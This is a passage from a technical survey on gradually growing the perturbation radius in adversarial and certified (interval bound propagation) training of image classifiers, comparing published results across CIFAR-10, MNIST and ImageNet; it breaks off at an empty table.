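The first quarter of the schedule matters little. Holding the radius at 4/255 instead of growing it from zero gained 0.6 points at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and made no clear difference on CIFAR-100.

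### Restarts and newer results at 16/255

Addepalli and colleagues also compare fixed-radius training at 16/255 with restarting from a network trained at a smaller radius. Shaeiri and colleagues did not make this comparison in their CIFAR-10 experiments, where their gradual schedules failed.

| Training with a target of 16/255 | Clean accuracy | Gradient attack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 | Square Attack, 16/255 |
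|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed radius | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 32.3% |
| PGD, restart | 72.0% | 49.2% | 23.0% | 30.2% |
| AWP, fixed radius | 71.6% | 40.9% | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| AWP, restart | 75.3% | 47.6% | 22.6% | 28.8% |

For PGD, restarting improves clean accuracy and robustness at 8/255 but lowers robustness at the target radius. For AWP, it improves all three, which suggests that fixed-radius AWP training ends at a poor solution. Plain PGD with a fixed radius still has higher robust accuracy at 16/255 than any of the restarts or the full Oracle-Aligned method, so there is no reason to use a schedule on CIFAR-10 if only that figure matters.

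Recent multi-step results also indicate that a radius of 16/255 does not by itself cause collapse. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which studies ways to make data useless for training, includes a baseline trained on unmodified data with seven-step PGD. The baseline's clean accuracy is 80.6% at 8/255 and 60.2% at 16/255. The paper does not report robust accuracy, so it confirms that the larger radius lowers clean accuracy but not that it improves robustness.

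Training with attacks that need less compute can now reach similar accuracy if it avoids the sudden failures typical of single-step training. *SORA* (2026) reports 61.2% clean accuracy and 29.2% robust accuracy for one single-step method at 16/255, although the robust figure comes from only a 10-step PGD attack.

Multi-step PGD may not be the best starting point at large radii. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) found that training on provable bounds alone outperformed 10-step PGD training at large radii on CIFAR-10, with shallower networks and longer runs. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between fixed and growing radii at 24/255 with a modern training recipe and AutoAttack.

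## Residual networks and vision transformers at ordinary radii

In the experiments so far, ramp-ups helped most where training at a fixed radius failed. Fixed-radius training usually converges at ordinary radii, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on larger photographs, but a ramp-up could still be useful there if it produced a better network. Two groups tested this and got different results.

### Short ramp-ups for residual networks

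Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, measured how much overlooked settings affect PGD training on CIFAR-10. In one test, they increased the radius linearly from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 of 110 epochs. They kept the weights from the epoch with the highest accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. Robust accuracy in the table is under AutoAttack at 8/255.

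| Length of ramp-up | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52% | 48.51% | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| 10 epochs | 82.64% | 48.44% | 86.66% | 51.88% |
| 15 epochs | 82.75% | 48.17% | 86.43% | 52.06% |
| 20 epochs | 82.78% | 48.48% | 86.73% | 51.70% |

All the differences were below 0.7 points. In all six comparisons, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell, which might be a real but tiny trade-off. But the three ramp-ups for each network were compared with the same baseline run, so an unrepresentative baseline could produce the same pattern. Warming up the learning rate over the same numbers of epochs made just as little difference. By contrast, a slightly different weight decay (a setting that pulls the weights towards zero) could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points.

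Pang and colleagues tested only short ramp-ups. Even the longest left 80 epochs at the full radius before the first learning-rate cut, long enough for any early advantage to disappear. The small CIFAR-10 gains that Liu and colleagues found at 8/255 came from ramp-ups that took half of each training period. Pang and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against a brief ramp-up at 8/255, but not against longer schedules such as the one Addepalli and colleagues used, which reaches the full radius only in the last epoch.

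### A ramp-up for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them through an operation called attention. Convolutional networks such as ResNets apply small filters to neighbouring pixels, which builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related. Transformers have fewer of these built-in assumptions, called inductive biases, and usually need more data or heavier data augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images.

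Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, looked for a better way to train these networks at a radius of 4/255. Bai and colleagues had earlier reported that adversarial training of the transformer DeiT failed with its standard recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues trained a different transformer, XCiT, which converged, but training was difficult in the first few epochs, so they tried increasing the radius linearly from the start.

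They first tested this on 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using a small XCiT with 3 million parameters. They measured robust accuracy with AutoPGD at a radius of 4/255.

| Length of ramp-up | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.46% | 30.48% |
| 5 epochs | 52.04% | 32.86% |
| 10 epochs | 54.62% | 33.84% |
| 20 epochs | 56.10% | 34.88% |
| 30 epochs | 56.12% | 34.54% |

A 20-epoch ramp-up gained 7.6 points of clean accuracy and 4.4 points of robust accuracy, far more than any difference in Pang and colleagues' test. The baseline may not be quite comparable, though, because its clean and robust accuracies are identical to those in the paper's comparison of architectures. That comparison repeated each batch three times with different augmentation, while the other experiments did not. If both tables report the same run, the augmentation could explain part of the gap.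 It would not explain why a 20-epoch ramp-up beat a 5-epoch one by 4.1 points in clean accuracy and 2.0 in robust accuracy.

On the full dataset, Debenedetti and colleagues used a larger XCiT with 26 million parameters and shortened the ramp-up to 10 epochs. They reasoned that the network would still see enough images with small perturbations because the dataset is ten times larger. Ten epochs on the full dataset contain about five times as many images as 20 epochs on the subset. They then added the parts of their recipe one at a time and tested each version with AutoAttack.

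| Recipe on full ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| With a 10-epoch ramp-up | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| Also with light augmentation | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| Also with ten times the weight decay | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Here the ramp-up adds only 0.3 points of clean accuracy and 0.7 points of robust accuracy, and the latter is about a twentieth of the recipe's total gain in robustness. Most of that gain comes from dropping the heavy augmentation, which blends pairs of images, pastes pieces of one into another, distorts them and erases random areas. Debenedetti and colleagues added the ramp-up first, while this augmentation was still in use. They did not test the finished recipe without the ramp-up, so its effect there is unknown.

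The ramp-up seems to have mattered more at 8/255. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to train the larger XCiT at this radius with the standard recipe as a baseline, but training failed. They then added the ramp-up and obtained a network they could use in later experiments. This fits the pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But they do not describe the failure in detail or report whether lighter augmentation alone would have prevented it.

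### Possible reasons for the difference

Debenedetti and colleagues read Pang and colleagues' result as evidence that gradually increasing the difficulty does not help networks with strong inductive bias, such as ResNets. They suggest that it can help transformers because transformers have weak inductive bias. This is a conjecture, since neither group trained both kinds of network under the same conditions with and without a ramp-up, and the two studies differ in dataset, radius, optimizer and training attack.

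Some of Debenedetti and colleagues' results also fit the conjecture poorly. The gain in robust accuracy was 4.4 points for one transformer but only 0.7 for another in the same family, so weak inductive bias cannot by itself produce a large gain. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, failed to train with heavy augmentation at 4/255 whether or not the radius grew, but reached 44.4% robust accuracy with the full recipe. Augmentation and weight decay determined whether ConvNeXt trained successfully, and the ramp-up could not make up for poor settings.

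Transformers can also do well without a ramp-up at this radius. Debenedetti and colleagues cite models from the EasyRobust software library that were trained with light augmentation but without the ramp-up or the larger weight decay. Two of these transformers reached 46.8% and 47.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.6% for the largest XCiT. They trained for 300 epochs, nearly three times as long as XCiT, so a ramp-up might still help in shorter runs.

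Network size may explain the difference better. The large gain came from a 3-million-parameter network, and the small one from a network almost nine times as large. Liu and colleagues found that a ramp-up let narrow networks train successfully on MNIST when they otherwise failed. But the amount of data changed along with the size of the XCiT network, so this too is only a guess.

Learning-rate warm-up is another possible factor. On full ImageNet, the learning rate grew over the same 10 epochs as the radius, so the first steps were small even in the baseline. Debenedetti and colleagues trained DeiT with heavy augmentation at a fixed radius, and they suspect they succeeded where Bai and colleagues failed because their learning-rate warm-up lasted 10 epochs instead of 5. If so, learning-rate warm-up may already have prevented some of the early problems that a radius ramp-up would address.

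The training attacks also differed, with Pang and colleagues using ten PGD steps and Debenedetti and colleagues mostly using one. The latter compared the loss after one step with the loss after 200. When they added only the ramp-up to the standard recipe, single-step attacks remained very weak, which gives little support to the idea that a ramp-up helps by making a single step more effective. With the full recipe, one step came much closer to the 200-step attack.

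A direct test would be to train a ResNet and a transformer of similar size on the same images with the same attack, each with and without a ramp-up.

### More attack steps at a fixed radius

The radius is only one way to make training harder over time. Bai and colleagues, for example, stabilized DeiT by increasing the strength of the augmentation over the first ten epochs. Other methods change the attack itself but allow it the full radius from the first attacked image:

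| What grows during training | What stays fixed |
|---|---|
| Radius | Usually the number of attack steps |
| Number of attack steps | Radius |
| Loss that the attack may reach | Radius and maximum number of steps |
| Share of images that the attack may change further | Radius and maximum number of steps |

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) increases the number of PGD steps during training. Training begins on clean images, moves to a one-step attack, and then adds one step at a time, up to seven on CIFAR-10. An attack with k steps uses a step size of ε/k, so even the one-step attack can move every pixel by the full 8/255. Extra steps let the attack correct its direction. The number of steps goes up when accuracy on held-out images has not improved for 10 epochs, and training resumes from the best weights so far.

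The curriculum alone made the network less robust. The next table gives results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. In the first column, an image counts as correct if the network resists every attack of up to seven steps. In the second, the network must also resist PGD with up to 100 steps, an optimization-based attack, and attacks computed on other networks.

| Training | Attacks of up to 7 steps | All attacks |
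|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 45.78% | 45.39% |
| Growing number of steps | 67.48% | 41.09% |
| Growing number of steps, with weaker attacks mixed in | 73.36% | 2.85% |

The curriculum taught the network to resist the coarse attacks used in training, but not finer ones. Shaeiri and colleagues found the same on MNIST at a radius of 0.5. Mixing weaker attacks into each batch, which was meant to stop the network from forgetting them, made the problem much worse.

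On SVHN with a radius of 12/255, ordinary training gave ResNet-50 a robust accuracy of 19.59%. This is exactly the share of test images that show a 1, so the network was probably labelling every image a 1, although Cai and colleagues suggest only that the network may have been too small. The curriculum prevented this, but the network's robust accuracy was then zero.

Their headline result of 65.93% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 also depends on rounding each pixel to one of 16 levels before classification. Rounding is unlikely to provide much protection at 8/255, because the levels are about 16/255 apart and an attacker can push nearly every pixel to a neighbouring level. It also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which hinders gradient-based attacks. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021) report in *SAT* that the method suffers from gradient masking. The comparison without rounding,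 41.09% against 45.39%, is therefore more informative.

Another approach stops the attack soon after the network misclassifies the image and allows more steps later in training. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes such curricula as improving clean accuracy while preserving robustness. When Pang and colleagues tested one version with ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points. Accuracy fell by less than one point under ten-step PGD, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack.

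### A limit on the loss

Sitawarin and colleagues keep the radius at its target and limit how badly the attack may fool the network. Their attack tries to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \psi(x+\delta)\le\lambda.$$

In their simpler method, P-SAT, ψ is the network's highest probability for any wrong class minus its probability for the correct class. It is negative when the network is right, zero at the decision boundary and close to 1 when the network is confidently wrong. The limit λ rises from 0 to 1 during training and has no effect once it reaches 1.

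With two classes, this is the same as a cap on the loss. If p is the probability of the correct class, then ψ = 1 − 2p, so ψ ≤ λ means that p is at least (1 − λ)/2. The loss can then be no higher than

$$-\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{2},$$

which is 0.69 at λ = 0, 1.39 at λ = 0.5 and 3.00 at λ = 0.9. PGD can respect the cap by stopping once it reaches the limit. With more than two classes, the same stopping rule is only an approximation.

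In one of the schedules, λ stays at 0 until epoch 30 and reaches 1 at epoch 70 of 100. While λ is 0, the attack stops changing an image once the network misclassifies it. Early training therefore uses many nearly clean images, much as in *MMA Training*. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the perturbations and found that they grew over the run. The method thus produces a kind of ramp-up that depends on the network and differs between images.

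Their second method, H-SAT, is meant to limit the curvature of the loss, which Liu and colleagues had linked to the perturbation radius. Computing the curvature for every image at every attack step would take too long, so H-SAT estimates it and updates only a growing share of the images, starting with those where the estimate is lowest. H-SAT needs about 50% more computation than ordinary adversarial training, while P-SAT is slightly faster than ordinary training because many attacks stop early.

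The table compares ordinary training with P-SAT under AutoAttack at the training radius. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and radius | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, robust | P-SAT, clean | P-SAT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, small ResNet | 80.7% | 45.2% | 84.0% | 44.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, WideResNet | 86.2% | 49.7% | 86.8% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255, small ResNet | 63.7% | 23.8% | 67.0% | 22.4% |
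| CIFAR-10, 24/255, small ResNet | 41.7% | 15.2% | 52.6% | 12.2% |
| Imagenette, 16/255 | 49.1% | 28.0% | 72.2% | 31.3% |
| Imagenette, 24/255 | 42.6% | 21.1% | 62.2% | 20.0% |
| MNIST, 0.45 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 97.9% | 58.5% |

At 8/255, the changes in robust accuracy are small and go in both directions. Sitawarin and colleagues say that the curriculum matters little at small radii because the attack seldom reaches the curriculum's limit. The effect grows with the radius, but on CIFAR-10 the curriculum mostly raises clean accuracy while lowering robust accuracy. At 24/255, P-SAT gains 10.9 points on clean images and loses 3.0 points under attack. The paper's measure of this trade-off is the sum of the two accuracies, which hides the loss of robustness. On Imagenette at 16/255, P-SAT improves both accuracies.

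Ordinary training at 24/255 did not collapse here, although it did in *MMA Training*. The starting learning rate was 0.05 here and 0.3 there, which strengthens the suspicion that the high rate contributed to the earlier collapse. The networks also differed, so the comparison is not conclusive.

The clearest success is on MNIST. Sitawarin and colleagues could not get ordinary training to work at a radius of 0.35 or above with any combination of optimizer, learning rate and random seed that they tried. P-SAT and H-SAT both worked at 0.45, as did an earlier method that stops PGD according to a measure of how close the attack is to its best possible result. The earlier method reached the highest robust accuracy of the three, 65.7%. All three allow the attack the full radius from the start, so weakening the attack early in training can be enough to prevent collapse, even without a small initial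 radius.

Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the benefits to a smoother loss landscape, which they expect to improve generalization. Their evidence for better generalization is thin. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images was 2.42 points for ordinary training and 2.33 for P-SAT, a difference well within the margin of error.

### A radius that shrinks

The schedule in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* starts with a radius of 8/255 and, from epoch 30 of 300, gradually reduces it to 0.8/255. The goal is clean accuracy on ImageNet. Each update combines the loss on clean images with the loss on perturbed ones, and all images share a single perturbation.

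| Augmentation | No adversarial images | Constant radius | Shrinking radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 72.90% | 74.57% | 74.87% |
| Heavy | 79.85% | 80.28% | 80.15% |

Shrinking the radius raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points with light augmentation and lowered it by 0.13 points with heavy augmentation, so the evidence for the schedule is weak. The paper reports that it helps only occasionally. The paper's radius is not comparable with the others in this section, because the perturbation adds up patterns at several scales and multiplies the coarsest, made of tiles 32 pixels wide, by 20. Some pixels can therefore change by much more than 8/255.

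The paper shrinks the radius because heavily perturbed images are too far from ordinary photographs to be useful late in training. This need not conflict with the case for a ramp-up, since whether the radius should grow or shrink depends on the final test as well as on which attacks make early training easier. A network that will face attacks at 8/255 should finish training at about that radius, while one that will mostly see clean images should finish close to zero.

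### Recent training recipes

Ramp-ups are not standard in recent work on adversarial training at ordinary radii. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) trains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs with ten-step PGD at 8/255, and its training details mention no radius schedule. For transformers, it follows *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) to keep training stable. For ImageNet, it follows *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) and trains for 50 epochs with two-step PGD. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyses a training algorithm that uses the same radius at every step.

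Growing radii are still used to train transformers with provable robustness. *LipShiFT* (2025) trains such a network for 500 epochs, raising the $\ell_2$ radius linearly from zero to 36/255. By the paper's formula, the radius reaches this target two thirds of the way through training, at about epoch 333, although the accompanying text gives three quarters. The radius then stays constant because, according to the paper, there is no reason to train beyond the radius to be certified. This ramp-up is far longer than the 10 to 20 epochs that Pang et al. and Debenedetti et al. tested.

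## Certified training with interval bounds

Ramp-ups of hundreds of epochs are common in certified training, which aims to prove that a network is robust. It minimizes an upper bound on the loss over all inputs within the radius, rather than the loss on the inputs an attack finds. If the bound for an image is low enough, no attack at that radius can change the network's answer.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) shows why a proof of robustness can be useful. One of the paper's MNIST networks classified an 8 correctly under PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts at a radius of 0.1, but an exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same radius that caused the network to classify the image as a 2.

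The usual measure is verified error, the share of test images for which the method could not prove correct classification under every perturbation within the radius. The true error under attack may be lower but cannot be higher. A constant classifier is easy to verify and has a verified error of 90% on CIFAR-10, so a useful network has to do better than that.

### An interval through a small network

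Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit in the network, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a linear layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, its outputs have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit's output never falls when its input rises, so applying ReLU to both limits gives the limits of its output.

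This example uses a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two classes. Its final layer outputs the lead, which is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. The network classifies an input correctly when the lead is positive.

| Quantity | Formula | Clean value | Interval at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input $x_1$ | | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Input $x_2$ | | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
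| Hidden unit a | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Hidden unit b | $x_1 + x_2$ | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Lead | $b - 2a - 0.1$ | 0.5 | −0.1 to 1.1 |

IBP's lower bound on the lead is negative, so IBP cannot prove that the network is right, even though no attack at this radius can make the network misclassify the input. Neither hidden unit drops below zero, so the lead equals $3x_2 - x_1 - 0.1$, and its lowest possible value is 0.1. IBP's bound is looser because it treats the units as if an attacker could choose a different input for each. It combines the lowest b, which needs $x_1 = 0.5$, with the highest a, which needs $x_1 = 0.7$.

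In this example, the lower bound from IBP is 0.5 − 6ε and the true worst case is 0.5 − 4ε. IBP can therefore prove robustness only for radii below about 0.083, although the network is robust up to 0.125. The gap can widen with every layer. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) compares this to rotating a square by 45 degrees and drawing an upright box around it. The new box is √2 times as wide as the square, and repeating the process enlarges it again.

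Interval bounds are attractive because they are fast to compute. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for interval bound propagation (IBP), 8.5 seconds for seven-step PGD and two minutes for a method with more elaborate bounds.

### The loss and its two schedules

To turn the intervals into a loss, Gowal and colleagues build a set of worst-case scores $\hat z$, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. They then mix the loss on these scores with the ordinary loss on the clean scores z:

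$$L=\kappa\,\ell(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\varepsilon),y).$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and κ is the weight of the clean part. In the small example, the clean loss is 0.47 and the IBP loss is 0.74. The true worst-case loss is 0.64, which a perfect attack would reach, while a weak attack would give a lower loss.

Both κ and the radius ε follow a schedule. During the clean warm-up, κ is 1 and ε is 0. During the ramp-up, ε grows linearly to the training radius while κ falls linearly to either 0 or ½, whichever works better. Training therefore becomes harder both because the perturbations grow and because the robust loss gets more weight. For example, halfway through a ramp to 0.4 with a final κ of ½, the radius is 0.2 and the robust loss has a weight of ¼.

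The training radius may be larger than the test radius. Gowal and colleagues made it 10% larger on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, they trained a network at 0.4 and also tested it at 0.2 and 0.3. Shi and colleagues later found that the extra 10% made little difference on CIFAR-10.

The radius schedule is the essential one of the two. Without it, Gowal and colleagues could not train any of their three network sizes on MNIST at a radius of 0.4. Their best accuracy was 11.35%, the constant-classifier score seen in the earlier MNIST experiments. With the schedule, the large network had a verified error of 14.88% and a clean error of 1.66%.

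The clean loss mainly stabilizes training. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) also trained with κ, the weight on the clean loss, at 0 after the clean warm-up. With a very long ramp on CIFAR-10, IBP reached a verified error of 71.22% at 8/255, compared with 70.81% when κ fell gradually from 1 to 0. With short ramps, however, IBP without the clean loss did not converge reliably across network designs.

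### How fast the intervals widen

Shi and colleagues calculated how much an untrained network widens its intervals. Suppose each unit in a layer has n inputs, and the initial weights are random and symmetric around zero. The width of a unit's interval is the sum of its input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of a weight. ReLU then removes half of the width on average, because positive and negative values are equally likely. From one layer to the next, the average width before ReLU therefore grows by a factor of

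$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|.$$

A growth factor of 1 would keep the interval widths stable. Under the common Xavier initialization, as Shi and colleagues use it, the average absolute weight in a layer with n inputs per unit is 1/(2√n), so the factor is √n/4. This is 6 for a layer with 576 inputs per unit and 45.25 for one with 32,768.

Their main network has seven layers. Between the first layer and the sixth, the intervals pass through two layers with 576 inputs per unit, two with 1,152 and one with 32,768. Without any normalization, the factors multiply to

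$$6 \times 6 \times 8.49 \times 8.49 \times 45.25 \approx 117{,}000.$$

Intervals this wide make the worst-case scores very large, and therefore the loss too. The easiest way to lower the loss is probably to make the output independent of the input, which would explain the 11.35%. The widths in an untrained network are proportional to the radius, so starting with a radius near zero keeps the intervals narrow at first and gives the network time to learn weights that keep them narrow as the radius grows.

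Loose interval bounds are mostly a problem at the start of training, because networks learn to tighten them as they train. Gowal and colleagues checked their trained networks with an exact but slow solver, using its result in place of the interval estimate wherever it finished in time. On MNIST with a perturbation radius of 0.4, this lowered the verified error only from 15.01% to 14.88%.

The choice of initialization also affects verified error. Kaiming initialization, another standard method, has a growth factor of 110.85 at 32,768 inputs. When Shi and colleagues used it instead of Xavier for plain IBP on CIFAR-10, verified error rose from 67.01% to 68.07%.

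### Why training switches neurons off

A network can also narrow its intervals by giving up neurons. Consider three ReLU units whose input intervals all have a width of 0.2:

| State of the unit | Input interval | Output interval | Output width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | −0.3 to −0.1 | 0 to 0 | 0 |
| Unstable | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Active | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 |

A unit that is inactive for an image and every allowed perturbation of it adds nothing to the width of the next layer's bounds, so training with the IBP loss encourages units to fall below zero. Such a unit can still be useful for another image, unlike a unit in the dead layers of attack-based training. But if too many units are inactive, the network loses capacity and the gradient has fewer paths back to the early layers.

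Shi and colleagues found that 90.6% of neurons were inactive and only 7.4% were active in a version of their CIFAR-10 network without batch normalization. The imbalance was worse with shorter ramps, probably because training can switch neurons off faster than it can find weights that keep the intervals narrow and still separate the classes. If so, a network can get through a short ramp and still end up with higher error.

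### How long the ramp has to be

Published recipes often use very long ramps. The table gives each schedule as clean epochs + ramp epochs + epochs at the full radius.

| Recipe | Schedule in epochs | Weight updates during the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, MNIST | 3 + 17 + 80 | 10,000 |
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 160 + 1,600 + 1,440 | 50,000 |
| Gowal and colleagues, ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels | 8 + 80 + 72 | 100,000 |
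| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 320 + 1,600 + 1,280 | 78,000 |

The CIFAR-10 ramps look extremely long when measured in epochs, partly because each update used 1,024 or 1,600 images. Batches this large mean few updates per epoch, and the weights adapt to the growing radius only through updates.

Morawiecki and colleagues trained the small MNIST network with the original IBP recipe and a target radius of 0.4, but increased the radius 2.5 times as fast. At that rate, the ramp would take about 4,000 updates instead of the original 10,000. Training did not converge, and the intervals in the hidden layers never stabilized.

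They then added a penalty on the squared width of the intervals in every layer:

$$\sum_{k}\|\overline z_k-\underline z_k\|^2,$$

where $\overline z_k$ and $\underline z_k$ are the upper and lower limits in layer k. With the same fast ramp, the network now trained successfully. This is good evidence that wide intervals were a cause of the failure and not just a symptom, since a penalty aimed only at the widths fixed it. The demonstration covers one small network, though.

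With the original schedule, the penalty lowered verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by more than 20 percentage points after 100 epochs. By the end of training, the two methods performed about equally well on most tests, so the penalty mainly saved time.

At 4/255, the verified error of plain IBP on the large network stayed at 100% for over 100 epochs, even though its clean error quickly dropped to about 20%. Morawiecki and colleagues interpret this as the network getting stuck in a local minimum. However, the ramp in their CIFAR-10 recipe lasts 150 epochs, so some of the delay may be because the network had not yet trained at the full radius. The version with the penalty improved steadily under the same schedule.

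### From tight bounds to intervals

If loose bounds cause trouble only early in training, another remedy is to start with tighter ones. Gowal and colleagues suggested this for deep and wide networks, and Zhang and colleagues developed it into CROWN-IBP.

CROWN-IBP first computes intervals for all hidden layers in the usual way. It then works backwards from the lead and replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. For a unit whose input z runs from l < 0 to u > 0, the lines are

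$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),$$

with α set to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise. Once every ReLU is linear, the whole network collapses into one linear function of the input, whose minimum is easy to compute. In the small example, both hidden units are never negative, so no approximation is needed. The backward pass recovers $3x_2 - x_1 - 0.1$ and the exact lower limit of 0.1, where plain IBP gives −0.1.

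The method mixes the two lower limits on the lead, m, with a weight β:

$$m=\beta\,m_{\text{linear}}+(1-\beta)\,m_{\text{interval}}.$$

Both bounds are valid, so their mixture is too. The weight on the linear bounds, β, falls from 1 to 0 as the radius grows. With a target radius of 8/255, training uses almost only the linear bounds at first, an equal mixture at 4/255, and only the interval bounds once the radius reaches 8/255.

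CROWN-IBP abandons the tighter linear bounds when the attack is strongest because, as Zhang and colleagues found, training only on those bounds restricts the network too much at large radii. They tracked the size of the weights in a small MNIST network while the radius grew from 0 to 0.3. With an earlier method based on linear bounds, the weights did not grow, and at a radius of about 0.2 they began to shrink while verified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and verified error stayed fairly stable.

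Linear bounds are not always tighter than interval bounds. On MNIST at radius 0.4, a network trained with IBP had a verified error of 16.76% when checked with intervals and 99.57% when checked with CROWN, the full linear method. One reason is that CROWN's lower line for a ReLU can go below zero, although the ReLU's output cannot. IBP training finds weights that give tight interval bounds, but the same weights can give very loose bounds under other methods.

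The comparison below uses the large network and the best verified error among three settings of κ.

| Dataset and test radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 14.80% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.19% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.81% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 78.12% | 76.80% |

Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout at 2/255, because linear bounds work better at small radii. CROWN-IBP's gain is largest at this radius, while at 16/255 it is only 1.3 points ahead.

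Papers often quote a lower figure for IBP at 8/255, the 68.44% reported by Gowal and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues asked them about it and report that the result needed an additional PGD training loss, and that IBP alone gave 73.52%. Comparing CROWN-IBP with 68.44% therefore understates the benefit of tighter early bounds.

### Three changes for a shorter ramp

Shi and colleagues kept the cheap intervals and changed the network and the loss instead.

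Their new initialization draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, which makes the growth factor exactly 1 for any number of inputs. For a layer with 32,768 inputs, the weights start about 40 times smaller than under the Xavier default.

They also put batch normalization after every layer. It shifts and rescales each unit's values using the mean and variance of clean images, which centres the intervals nearer to zero and leaves fewer units permanently inactive. Earlier certified networks lacked it in some or all layers.

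Finally, they added two penalties that apply only until the radius reaches its target:

- The width penalty takes effect when the average interval in a layer is more than twice as wide as at the input.
- The balance penalty takes effect when active neurons contribute less than half or more than twice as much as inactive ones to a layer's mean or variance.

The weight of both penalties is proportional to 1 − ε/ε*, where ε* is the target radius. The penalties are therefore strongest at the start, when the intervals are most likely to explode, and fall to zero when ε reaches ε*.

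The radius grows exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp (20 epochs of an 80-epoch ramp) and linearly after that, so it stays very small for longer than in a fully linear ramp. The clean warm-up before the ramp lasts one epoch on CIFAR-10, and MNIST has none. This suggests that certified training doesn't need the hundreds of clean epochs used in earlier recipes, although Shi and colleagues did not vary the clean phase separately.

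All methods in the next table use the seven-layer network with batch normalization after every layer.

| Dataset, radius and schedule | Plain IBP | CROWN-IBP, faster version | With all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4, 0 + 20 + 50 | 12.03% | 12.04% | 11.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 1 + 20 + 49 | 69.88% | 71.29% | 68.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 1 + 80 + 79 | 67.01% | 69.67% | 65.58% |

The full method reaches a lower verified error in 160 epochs than Zhang and colleagues reached in 3,200. Training takes about 2.6 hours on one graphics card. Shi and colleagues estimate that an earlier 2,000-epoch CROWN-IBP recipe would need more than 14 hours on four cards.

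The poor results for CROWN-IBP come partly from a shortcut that makes it faster but works badly with short schedules. Without the shortcut and with full batch normalization, CROWN-IBP reached 66.93% on the 160-epoch schedule, almost the same as plain IBP. Tighter early bounds seem to add little once the network is properly normalized.

The number of ramp epochs fell by a factor of 20, but the number of updates fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.5. Each update uses 128 images, so 80 epochs contain about 31,000 updates, compared with 50,000 and 78,000 in the older CIFAR-10 recipes. The shorter ramp saves computation because the network processes fewer images, but it is weaker evidence that a network can adapt to a growing radius in far fewer steps.

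On MNIST, the 20-epoch ramp has about 4,700 updates, not many more than the 4,000 with which Morawiecki and colleagues saw plain IBP fail. Here plain IBP converged without any penalty on the interval widths. The network was larger, the learning rate was lower and the ramp started smoothly, but full batch normalization was probably an important reason too.

### Which change matters most

Shi and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with different parts of the method, running each version five times. The table shows average verified error at 8/255.

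| Version | 1 + 20 + 49 | 1 + 80 + 79 |
|---|---|---|
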